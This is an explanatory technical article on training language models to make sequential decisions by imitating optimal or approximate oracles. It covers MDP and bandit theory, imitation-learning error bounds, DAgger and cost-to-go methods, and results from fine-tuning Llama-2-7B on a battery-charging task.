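# Training language models to make decisions: imitating an optimal-action oracle or learning from exploratory data

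## Decisions, oracles and the two kinds of training data

In sequential decision-making, each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation in which the next action is chosen. Examples include treating a patient over several visits and steering a software agent through a website. A language model can learn to make such decisions from text. The most direct method is imitation, also called behaviour cloning, in which an oracle solves many example tasks and the model learns to predict its choices from the resulting training text. An oracle here means any procedure that supplies action labels for a model to copy. The other kind of training data is exploratory. It consists of records of interaction in which actions were chosen at random, by an imperfect policy or to gain information, rather than from knowledge of what was best.

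Imitation has two difficulties. The quality of the labels may limit the quality of the trained policy (the supervision ceiling), and nobody may be able to compute good labels for hard tasks. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned a pretrained language model on optimal actions and acknowledge that their oracle "may be hard to compute once the problem becomes complex". How much either difficulty matters depends on which oracle is used and what it would mean to outperform it.

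### A battery, a faulty gauge and a choice of jobs

In the simplest test task of Zhang and colleagues, a device has ten energy levels, from 0 to 9, and in each period it either works or charges. Working at level *s* gives a reward of *s*/9 and, with probability *p*, lowers the level by one. Charging gives a reward of −0.02 and, with probability *p*, raises the level by one. The aim is to maximize the total reward over *T* periods.

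This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (here the energy levels), a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, a horizon $T$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, from what the decision maker has observed. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return:

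$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big]$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Averaging it over the policy's own choices gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is how far an action beats that average. For the optimal policy the Q-function obeys Bellman's equation:

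$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

When the horizon is finite and every term on the right is known, one can solve the equation by backward induction. This method starts from the last period, where only the immediate reward counts, and works backwards.

If *p* = 0.8, there is no discounting, and the device is at energy level 1 with two periods left, the optimal action is to charge, even though working gives a higher immediate reward. In the last period the device should work at whatever level it has reached. Working now earns 1/9, plus another 1/9 if the level does not drop, which has probability 0.2, for an average total of 0.133. Charging now loses 0.02 and then earns 2/9 with probability 0.8 or 1/9 with probability 0.2, for an average total of 0.18.

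Compare a policy that tosses a coin in the first period and works in the second. Its value at level 1 is 0.157, so charging has an advantage of about 0.023 and working one of about −0.023. Zhang and colleagues score policies by the optimality gap, which divides the shortfall by the optimal reward and averages over test tasks:

$$\text{optimality gap}=\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*)}$$

For the coin-tosser the gap is 13%. This ratio can mislead, because a small loss becomes a large percentage when even the optimal policy earns little. Regret instead adds up the losses over time. A coin-tosser that never learns accumulates a regret of 2.3 over a hundred such episodes, while one that switched to charging after ten would stay at 0.23.

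Now suppose the gauge is faulty. It shows the true level with probability *q* and otherwise shows one of the nine wrong levels, each equally likely. This makes the task a partially observed MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the hidden state. The decision maker has to act on the history of readings, actions and rewards, or on a belief, which is a probability for every level, updated by Bayes' rule at each step. Suppose *q* = 0.8 and all levels are equally likely at the start. After a first reading of 1, level 1 has a probability of 80%. The device charges, and the next reading is 7. Energy cannot have risen by six levels, so at least one reading was wrong. Bayes' rule now gives 45% to level 7, 36% to level 2 and a little to each of the others.

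The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the decision, so an optimal policy needs nothing else. But planning over beliefs can take far more computation. With an exact gauge, backward induction over ten periods covers 100 combinations of level and period. With the faulty gauge, ten periods allow about five trillion sequences of readings and actions, each of which may lead to a different belief. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the general problem "wildly intractable".

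A problem is also partially observed when a fixed part of the environment is hidden. Murphy therefore classes the case where the gauge is exact but *p* is unknown as a POMDP too. A language-model agent in unfamiliar software is in much the same position. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) uses the POMDP as its general description of an agent in an environment.

Finally, plug the device into the mains, so that energy stops mattering. What remains is a choice among, say, three kinds of job, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. This is a multi-armed bandit: an MDP with one state and one step, repeated for $T$ rounds, in which the learner sees only the reward of the job it chose. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of job $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the best mean. The regret is then

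$$R(T)=\mu^*T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

Nothing the learner does changes the environment. The whole difficulty is that finding out which job is best uses up rounds.

### From a record to a training text

A language model reads strings, so an encoder writes each trajectory out under a fixed scheme, with a marker before every observation, action and reward. In the format of Zhang and colleagues, a device at level 3 that works and drops a level yields observation 3, action 1 (their code for work), reward 0.33, observation 2, and so on. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens $u_1,\dots,u_L$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

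$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big]$$

This is the ordinary next-token objective, with no term for reward. It trains the model to imitate the oracle because some of the tokens are the oracle's actions. These tokens contribute $-\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid H_t)$ to the loss, where $H_t$ is the history up to the current observation. This term falls as the model assigns more probability to the oracle's actions. The remaining tokens train the model to predict how the environment responds. At test time, Zhang and colleagues restrict the output to action tokens and take the most probable one.

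A label of this sort omits how much better the best action is than the others. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts the "hard label" of imitation, which is only the action the expert chose, with distillation, in which the student network matches the teacher's probabilities for all the actions. At level 1 with two periods left, charging beats working by 0.047. The label would still be "charge" if the margin were a hundred times larger, so the loss function does not distinguish a serious mistake from a harmless one.

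The policy that controls the device during data collection can differ from the one that supplies the action labels. In the battery experiments, one optimal policy does both. An experimenter could instead let a random policy control the device and label each state with the action the oracle would take there. This choice affects coverage, which is how much of the state and action space needed by a good policy appears in the data. An optimal policy seldom reaches bad states, so its data contain few examples of recovering from them.

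A model can also keep improving after training has ended. In in-context reinforcement learning, the model's weights stay fixed, and it chooses actions based on a record in its prompt of interactions with a new task. For a battery with unknown *p*, a few transitions in the prompt suggest whether the level changes almost every time or only half the time. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical sign as performance that rises as the record grows. Imitation alone can produce this improvement. In Algorithm Distillation, a method of Laskin and colleagues, a transformer learns to copy the actions in the whole learning history of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including the poor early episodes, so it learns to reproduce the algorithm's improvement as well as its actions. How the network does this is less settled. One hypothesis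 is that it runs a learning algorithm in its forward pass. For early systems that generalised poorly, Moeini and colleagues offer a simpler hypothesis, that the network may just recognise which training task the new one resembles and act as if it were in that task.

### Three kinds of oracle

The word "oracle" covers procedures of very different quality. The best is a solver with complete information about the task, such as backward induction with a known *p*, which produces optimal labels. For a bandit, whoever generated the task can look up the arm with the highest mean. But which action is optimal depends on the information the solver has. For the faulty gauge, Zhang and colleagues run backward induction over beliefs, using *p* and *q* but not the true level. A solver with access to the true level would be a privileged oracle, meaning that it has information the model cannot observe when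 it acts. Even the exact-gauge solver is privileged in one respect, because it is given *p*, which the model must infer.

A good learning algorithm starts without any such knowledge. The standard example is the upper confidence bound rule, UCB. In the version called UCB1, the learner tries every job once and from then on picks the job with the largest value of

$$\bar\mu_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_t(a)}}$$

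where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the job's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ the number of times the learner has tried it. A job can score high because it has paid well, or because so few tries leave room for it to be good. Suppose job A has paid 600 times in 1,000 tries, job B 400 times in 1,000 and job C twice in five, with *T* = 10,000. The scores are 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so UCB1 takes job C. If C goes on paying two times in five, UCB1 returns to A only when C has had about 160 tries. That looks wasteful, but it buys a guarantee. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves, expected regret with $K$ jobs grows no faster than the order of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, and no algorithm can beat the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ on every bandit.

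Thompson sampling, developed in 1933 for the design of clinical trials, uses randomness to explore instead. It keeps a probability distribution over each job's success rate, draws one rate from each distribution and takes the job with the highest draw. If all rates were equally plausible at the start, a job's distribution after *m* successes and *n* failures is Beta(*m* + 1, *n* + 1). In the three-job case, which comes from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the method picks A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B practically never. Each figure equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the job is the best one. A greedy rule would keep choosing A and so would probably never reveal whether C was better. Posterior sampling applies the same idea to MDPs. It draws one task from those still plausible, which for the battery means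 one value of *p*, acts optimally for that task during an episode, then updates the distribution over tasks.

Both algorithms are near-optimal over a long run, although many of their individual actions are not the best available. A model that copies UCB1 learns from records that include its trials of job C, whereas a solver's labels give the best job from the first round, before anyone without privileged knowledge could have found it.

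The remaining kind of oracle is a strong approximate policy or a search program, whose labels are good but may not be optimal. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict optimal actions from a record of interactions, and also tried labels from agents that had learned by reinforcement learning. A search program looks ahead from the current state and compares the futures it finds. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) credits Kocsis and Szepesvári with extending UCB in 2006 to planning over a tree of possible moves, which proved very successful in programs that play Go. Such an oracle may be far stronger than any human player, yet there is no proof that its moves are best. Unlike an exact solver, it can also improve, often just by searching longer.

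### Three ways to exceed a teacher

When researchers report that a model outperforms its teacher, they can mean three different things, and only one of them breaks the supervision ceiling.

A model can earn more reward than the oracle that labelled its data if the oracle is UCB1 or a search program, because these do not collect all the available reward. It cannot beat an optimal oracle that has at least as much information as it does, except by luck in a finite test. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to produce better solutions than its expert, and the exceptions they list combine imitation with some other mechanism.

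A model may instead earn more than the policy that collected its data, but this is much less impressive when the labels come from another source. Lee and colleagues collected data from a set of bandits using a form of Thompson sampling that ignored a structure common to all the rewards. Their model ended with clearly lower regret than that algorithm, but its labels were the optimal actions, supplied by an oracle that the model did not surpass.

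The model may also decide faster than the solver. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that algorithmic experts are often slow and need a lot of memory, while a trained network answers quickly and may cope with problems too large for the expert. A language model's prediction time grows with the record in its prompt, though they describe a trained network's as fixed. Still, for the battery with the faulty gauge, a short computation per decision replaces a calculation over trillions of possible histories, which could justify giving up a few per cent of the reward. The saving comes only when the model is used. Somebody still has to run the solver on every training task, so where the solver can't handle the large problems, the model must learn from small ones, which may not be similar enough.

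## How close an imitator can get to its oracle

Once someone can run an oracle on the training tasks, the next thing to know is how much of its reward the model will keep. Much of the theory rests on one identity, which compares any two policies on the same task. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Without discounting it reads

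$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The states and actions come from running $\pi$, but the advantages belong to $\pi'$. Each term is what the step-$t$ action gains or loses, compared with the average choice of $\pi'$, if $\pi'$ takes over straight afterwards. (The state has to include the number of periods left and, when the gauge is faulty, the whole history.)

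The proof uses a hybrid policy that follows $\pi$ for the first $t$ steps and $\pi'$ for the rest, so it is $\pi'$ at $t=0$ and $\pi$ at $t=T$. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single decision by $\pi'$ with one by $\pi$, which changes the expected return by the expected advantage of that decision. These changes add up to the full difference in expected return between the two policies. For the battery at level 1 with two periods left, the coin-tosser works half the time, and working has an advantage of −0.047 under the optimal policy, so the identity gives a loss of 0.023, as before.

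Now let $\pi'$ be the optimal policy. It takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so no action has a positive advantage and no term in the sum is positive. Therefore, no policy with the same information can beat an optimal oracle in expected reward.

### What cross-entropy copies

An imperfect oracle leaves some positive advantages unused, so a better policy exists. Imitation does not look for it. Write $\pi_o$ for the oracle. At a history $h$, the expected loss on the action token is

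$$-\sum_a \pi_o(a\mid h)\log p_\theta(a\mid h)=\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_o(\cdot\mid h)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_o(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

The first term is the oracle's randomness, which training cannot change. The second measures the distance between the model's action probabilities and the oracle's, and is zero only when they match. With unlimited data and a network able to represent the oracle, the model learns the oracle's action probabilities, including its mistakes, at every history the data cover.

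Suppose the oracle wrongly works in 30% of its visits to level 1 with two periods left. The model learns to work there with probability 0.3, and sampling from it loses the same 0.014 per visit that the oracle loses. (Low-temperature sampling, which favours the likeliest action, would remove this minority mistake, though not one the oracle usually makes.)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, treats the supervision ceiling as a strict limit. That is correct for the target of the loss, but the ceiling is only a good rule of thumb for how much reward the model can earn.

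### One mistake in a hundred

A real model has finite data and will sometimes disagree with its oracle. The classic result on what this costs comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. It follows from the identity with the two policies swapped, so that the states are the oracle's and the Q-function is the model's:

$$J(\pi_o)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_o}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi_o(s_t))-Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big]$$

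Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the model disagree with a deterministic oracle in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the oracle visits. Where they agree, the term is zero. Where they disagree, it can be as large as all the reward still to come, which is at most $T$. There are $T$ steps, so

$$J(\pi_o)-J(\pi)\le T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other is the harm a single mistake can do. The harm can be that large because the mistake may lead to a state that appears in no demonstration, where the model is likely to err again.

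Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version that is easy to calculate. The model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and, after its first error, is lost and earns nothing. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and forfeits $T-t+1$ steps of reward. For an oracle that earns 1 per step and a model with a 1% error rate, the figures are:

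| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Expected loss if the first error is fatal | 0.53 | 37.2 |
| Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss if each error costs one step | 0.1 | 1 |

When errors are fatal, making a task ten times as long increases the lost reward seventyfold. The last row shows how much the loss depends on the task. In the battery task, a wrong action leaves the battery's level a little too low or too high, and an optimal policy that took over could correct this with the loss of a few periods' reward, however long the horizon.

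### Labels for the model's own states

An optimal oracle's own trajectories seldom show such repairs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for collecting the missing examples. DAgger trains a first model on the oracle's trajectories, then runs that model and records the action the oracle would have taken in each state the model reached. It adds these labels to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats the process with the new model. In early rounds the oracle can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor model does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

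The gain comes from applying the identity in its original direction, with the model's states and the oracle's Q-function. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the loss when the oracle takes over afterwards, and the model errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on its own states, the total loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. With enough rounds, DAgger comes within a constant of this bound, where $\epsilon$ is now the error of the best available policy on the collected states. When $u$ is small, the loss grows at most linearly with the horizon, as in the last row of the table. When the oracle can't recover from a mistake, such as a step off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

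Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a near-optimal planner, and it outperformed earlier approaches in both. The method needs an oracle that can provide an action for any state. Backward induction meets this requirement because it computes an action for every level and period, but a file of old demonstrations does not.

Recent work has revived the idea for language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) includes a scheme in which the student takes the first steps and the teacher completes the task. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a teacher corrects a web agent's attempts in a single round, using only text. This kind of teacher can make mistakes an exact solver can't, such as misidentifying which step went wrong or referring to something the agent never observed.

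A common variant is on-policy distillation, where the student acts and the teacher scores every token the student produces. When this fails, a plausible cause is compounding error, where the student's mistakes lead it to states in which the teacher is no longer reliable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this by having the teacher take over in late states where the untrained student had disagreed with it most. The teacher still finished tasks, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same states, so compounding error can't fully explain the failures.

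### Labels that say what a mistake costs

DAgger still counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out the absurd result that a learner driving near a cliff can make the expert very easy to imitate by driving straight off, because from then on the expert just steers straight ahead.

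AggreVaTe labels actions with the oracle's cost-to-go, which is the total cost from that action onwards if the oracle makes all later decisions. It runs the current model up to a random moment, tries an action, lets the oracle take over until the end and records the cost. A disastrous action, such as driving off a cliff, therefore gets a very high cost, and the model learns to choose actions with low costs.

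These labels can also help a model outperform a poor oracle. The action with the highest $Q^{\pi_o}$ never has a negative advantage relative to the oracle, so by the identity, a policy that always picks it earns at least as much as the oracle. When the oracle is the coin-tosser, a model that copies its actions earns 0.157, while a model that picks the action with the highest oracle Q-value charges and earns the optimal 0.18.

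One round of improvement isn't always enough to reach the optimum. A worse oracle might work in the first period and charge, pointlessly, in the last, for a total of 0.091. The model learns from the labels to work in the last period. But the first-period labels are calculated as if the oracle will still waste the last period, so charging first is valued at −0.04 and working first at 0.091. The model therefore works in both periods and earns 0.133, which is more than the oracle earns but less than the optimum.

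Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, deal with this by sometimes letting the model finish the trajectory itself. In their algorithm, LOLS, the oracle completes a trial with probability $\beta$, and the current model does so otherwise. In the battery case, the model has already learned to work in the last period, so its own completions favour charging first (0.18 against 0.133). The averaged labels favour charging when $\beta$ is below about 0.26. In general, they guarantee, up to an error term that may not vanish, that the learned policy either improves substantially on the oracle or is competitive with it and nearly locally optimal, meaning that changing any one decision would gain little.

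They tested it on dependency parsing, where a program builds a sentence's grammatical tree through a series of actions. The scores below are the percentage of words attached to the correct parent when the model chose the states. The mixture used $\beta = 0.5$.

| Oracle | Oracle completes | Mixture completes | Model completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
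| Arbitrary legal actions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With an oracle that chose arbitrarily among legal actions, the mixture came within 1.3 points of the best result from an optimal oracle. Imitation alone did not achieve this. The learner also had a reward signal, since the training data contained the correct trees and every completed trial therefore came with a true score. Progress can also be slow. Chang and colleagues construct problems where changing one decision at a time takes on the order of $2^T$ updates to reach even a local optimum.

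Cost-to-go labels can also mislead a learner when the oracle is more skilled than the learner can become. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short, narrow road between cliffs, while the learner could only manage a longer, safer one. The narrow road has a low cost-to-go for the expert, so the learner trained on these labels takes it and eventually falls off.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

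So far the error rate has been a given. How fast it falls with more demonstrations is a statistical question, and the answer depends on what the learner may assume. Rajaraman and colleagues assume very little: there are $|S|$ states, and the right action in a state may be different at every time step. With $N$ demonstrations, the worst-case loss is then of order

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

No algorithm can improve on this rate, even if the oracle is deterministic and the learner may query it while acting for $N$ episodes. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate, so DAgger has no advantage in the worst case. At states it has never visited, the learner knows neither what the oracle would do nor where the actions lead. Knowing the transition probabilities reduces the achievable loss to order $|S|T^{3/2}/N$, against a lower bound of $|S|T/N$.

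A transformer is in a better position, because it uses the same weights at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show what follows for a deterministic oracle. Let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and $R$, and let the learner choose from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the oracle. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in SFT, then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

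$$J(\pi_o)-J(\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss within 1% of $R$, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. (A large network corresponds to a vastly bigger $\Pi$, so the useful part is the scaling and not the number.)

The proof considers whole trajectories. The model and the oracle take the same actions until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement during an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. Switching from the oracle's states to the model's therefore adds no error to the bound. A disagreement can reduce the episode's reward by at most $R$, and fitting the logarithmic loss reduces the probability of a disagreement in proportion to $1/N$.

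This does not contradict the table of 1% errors, where the error rate stayed fixed as the task got longer. The error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer if every step of a longer demonstration helps train the same weights.

The loss still grows linearly with the horizon if the reward at each step can be as high as 1, because $R$ is then $T$. If the policy also shares no parameters across steps, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic penalty returns. The penalty can also return with a randomised oracle, such as Thompson sampling, because the loss then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the worst case. Querying the oracle does not, in general, remove the penalty in the randomised case.

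In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues scaled rewards to account for episode length and found that loss did not increase significantly as episodes got longer. On a bracket-closing task, loss rose with length, apparently because longer strings required a more complicated policy. They also describe contrived two-step problems where DAgger needs a few episodes and offline imitation needs very many, because the oracle's first action is hard to copy but its consequences are easy to correct.

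### When the model cannot represent its oracle

The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the oracle. Experiments by Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, suggest that this assumption may matter more than the horizon for language models. The researchers produced experts by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own base model, so the student could represent them. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor speed. But when they trained a 3-billion-parameter student for grade-school mathematics on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores above 95%, SFT fell well short of the teacher.

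Their explanation applies even to a single decision. Suppose the expert's answers are all correct, but only one in $C$ is an answer the student could learn to produce. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $C$. On-policy distillation can avoid this bottleneck because the expert rates answers that the student itself produces. However, the ratings have to track correctness, and a strong expert's ratings do not always do so. One 7-billion-parameter expert raised a student's average score on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another of the same size raised the same student's score only to 27.1%.

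An imitator may not need to copy its oracle closely. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with a much smaller model distilled from it. The models' distributions of response length alone differed by 30% in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event), but their scores differed by 5.5 points.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that matching the demonstrator is the wrong goal when many answers are acceptable. In its simplest example, every demonstration gives the answer 0, and two hypotheses fit the data perfectly: only 0 is correct, or both 0 and 1 are. Maximum likelihood over all policies that answer correctly under either hypothesis may therefore output 1 on new questions and, if only 0 is correct, be wrong nearly every time, even though every demonstration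 was correct. The paper gives a different learner that succeeds if the rule for correctness comes from a small known class. The failure of maximum likelihood here is a worst-case result about a very permissive set of policies, so it doesn't predict that ordinary SFT will fail like this.

The horizon still matters in some settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that no horizon-free guarantee exists for models that learn single steps and must then chain them together. Such models are not trained on complete trajectories, unlike those in the theorem of Foster and colleagues. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a recent result that, when the expert is corrupted in a known way, offline learning and an on-policy algorithm differ exponentially in their dependence on the horizon.

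### Two shortfalls

All these guarantees measure the model against its oracle. Its distance from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has another part:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_o)}_{\text{oracle's shortfall}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_o)-J(\pi)}_{\text{model's shortfall}}$$

Suppose the optimal policy earns 100, the oracle 90 and the model 80. If the gap between the model and the oracle shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, ten times as many demonstrations bring the model to 89 and a hundred times as many bring it to 89.9. More demonstrations or DAgger's queries can reduce only this gap, and may not close it if the network is too small to represent the oracle. Reducing the 10-point gap between the oracle and the optimal policy requires a better oracle.

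The model's shortfall can be negative, as when a model trained on cost-to-go labels outperformed a poor teacher. With exact optimal labels, the model can't outperform the oracle. If the solver had exactly the same information as the model, the oracle's shortfall is zero, and the model's shortfall accounts for the entire optimality gap.

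## Fine-tuning a language model on optimal actions

On the battery task with an exact gauge, Zhang and colleagues took their labels from an exact solver, so the optimality gaps they report show how much reward a language model gives up when nothing is wrong with its labels. (The gaps include whatever it loses by having to infer *p*.)

### From solved tasks to a trained model

Each training task has a *p* drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, and a solver finds the best actions by backward induction. With *p* = 0.8 and two periods left, charging is better at levels 0 and 1, and working is better from level 2 up. The solver stores the value of the better action (0.18 at level 1, 0.356 at level 2, 0.578 at level 3) and moves back a period. With three periods left, working at level 2 is worth 0.437 and charging 0.513, so the best action at that level changes to charging. The best action also depends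 on *p*. At level 1 with two periods left, charging is better only if *p* is above 0.59. To match the solver, a model must account for the level, the number of periods left and *p*, which the text does not state.

The researchers gave the device two charge actions with identical effects, for a total of three actions, which made the choice slightly harder. They ran the optimal policy for 15 episodes on each task and wrote each episode out as a string. The largest scale, 3,200 tasks with a horizon of 15, produced 720,000 labelled decisions.

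Their base model was Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Updating every weight would be expensive, so they froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters. For each weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training about half a million numbers instead of 17 million. The frozen weights take up four bits each, and the whole process fits on one GPU, where a run with its evaluation took between a few hours and four days.

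The researchers drew 100 new tasks for the test. The prompt for each task contained two complete episodes played by the optimal policy for that task, followed by the episode in progress. The model chose actions from this text alone, with its weights fixed.

### Results by horizon

The table gives the average optimality gap with an exact gauge. DPT, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, is Lee and colleagues' method, which starts from an untrained network.

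| | 5 periods | 10 periods | 15 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 57.6% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompting only | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.2% |
| DPT | 7% | 26% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned, optimal demonstrations | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned, random demonstrations | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |

With five periods, the untuned model does fairly well when prompted with two demonstrations. With 15, it does hardly better than chance, and fine-tuning cuts its gap by almost two-thirds. Fine-tuning also needed more training tasks at longer horizons. At 15 periods the gap fell from about 30% with 100 tasks to 15% with 3,200, while at five periods a few tasks were enough. Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, so the prompting row is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same two demonstrations.

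The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. It gives the results when Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimal demonstrations in the prompt with episodes of random play. At five periods the gap rose from about 3% to about 20%, worse than the untuned model's gap with optimal demonstrations. There are two plausible reasons. Random episodes supply transitions, which are evidence about *p*, but not the good actions that the model can copy from an optimal demonstration when it reaches the same level. The model had also trained on optimal play, so a prompt full of random actions was unlike anything in its training data.

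The optimal demonstrations came from solving the test task itself, and anyone who can do that has little need of the model. The set-up makes more sense when demonstrations exist but the policy that produced them isn't available, as when a hospital has records of a good doctor's decisions. When there are no such records, the 20% figure is more relevant.

The researchers also tested the model on batteries with *p* between 0.3 and 0.5, outside the training range, and the gaps were even smaller, at zero, 6% and 7%. They suggest these tasks may be easier because the level changes less often. The two-period case supports this suggestion. At level 1, charging is never worthwhile when *p* is below 0.59, so the solver's choice there no longer depends on *p*. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model would perform well on harder unfamiliar tasks.

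DPT's gap at 15 periods is about the same as that of the untuned language model and close to that of random play, so it seems to have barely learned the task. The researchers took its training contexts from the optimal trajectories, whereas Lee and colleagues had used more varied records, and DPT apparently saw only the current episode, without the two demonstrations. The two systems also differ in size and pretraining. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the comparison with DPT can't show that starting from a pretrained language model was what helped.

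### Faulty gauges and uncertain models

With the faulty gauge and ten periods, the fine-tuned model had a gap of 16% when the gauge was right half the time (*q* = 0.5), 10% at *q* = 0.8 and 9% at *q* = 1. DPT's gaps were 22%, 25% and 26%. Each gap is a percentage of what the best policy for that gauge earns, and that policy earns less when the gauge is poor, so the model's 16% loss at *q* = 0.5 is a share of a smaller total.

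At *q* = 1 the gauge is exact, and the task seems to be the same as the ten-period task in the table, where the gap was 15%. The gaps in these two versions of the experiment differ by six points, so small differences elsewhere may not be meaningful.

The faulty gauge may also be less of a handicap than it seems, because the text of an episode includes the rewards, and working at level *s* gives a reward of *s*/9. If the recorded rewards are the true ones, every period of work reveals the level at which the device worked. The belief update that Zhang and colleagues define uses only actions and readings. The model could then use information that the oracle does not, and the oracle's reward would not be a strict upper bound on the model's.

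In the hardest version, an ambiguous POMDP (APOMDP), the planner also doesn't know which model of the task is right. It has a set of one, three or five candidate models, each with its own transition and observation probabilities. The oracle values an action by mixing two forecasts of future reward, one from the least favourable model and one from the most favourable. The parameter $\alpha$ is the weight on the least favourable forecast, so the oracle is fully pessimistic at $\alpha=1$ and fully optimistic at $\alpha=0$.

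With a pessimistic oracle, the fine-tuned model's gap grew from 15% to 22% as the set of models grew from one to five, and DPT's grew from 26% to 37%. With an optimistic oracle, the fine-tuned model's gap shrank as the set grew. Which action counts as "optimal" here depends on the attitude to risk that the experimenter chooses. A model trained on the pessimistic oracle learns to act cautiously even if bolder actions would have earned more reward under the true model.

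### Finding a hidden goal

Zhang and colleagues also used Darkroom, a task from Lee and colleagues. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with a hidden goal and earns 1 for every step on which it stays put on the goal cell. An episode lasts 100 steps. The researchers trained the model on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. The oracle collected a reward of about 92, and the model collected about 87, about 95% as much.

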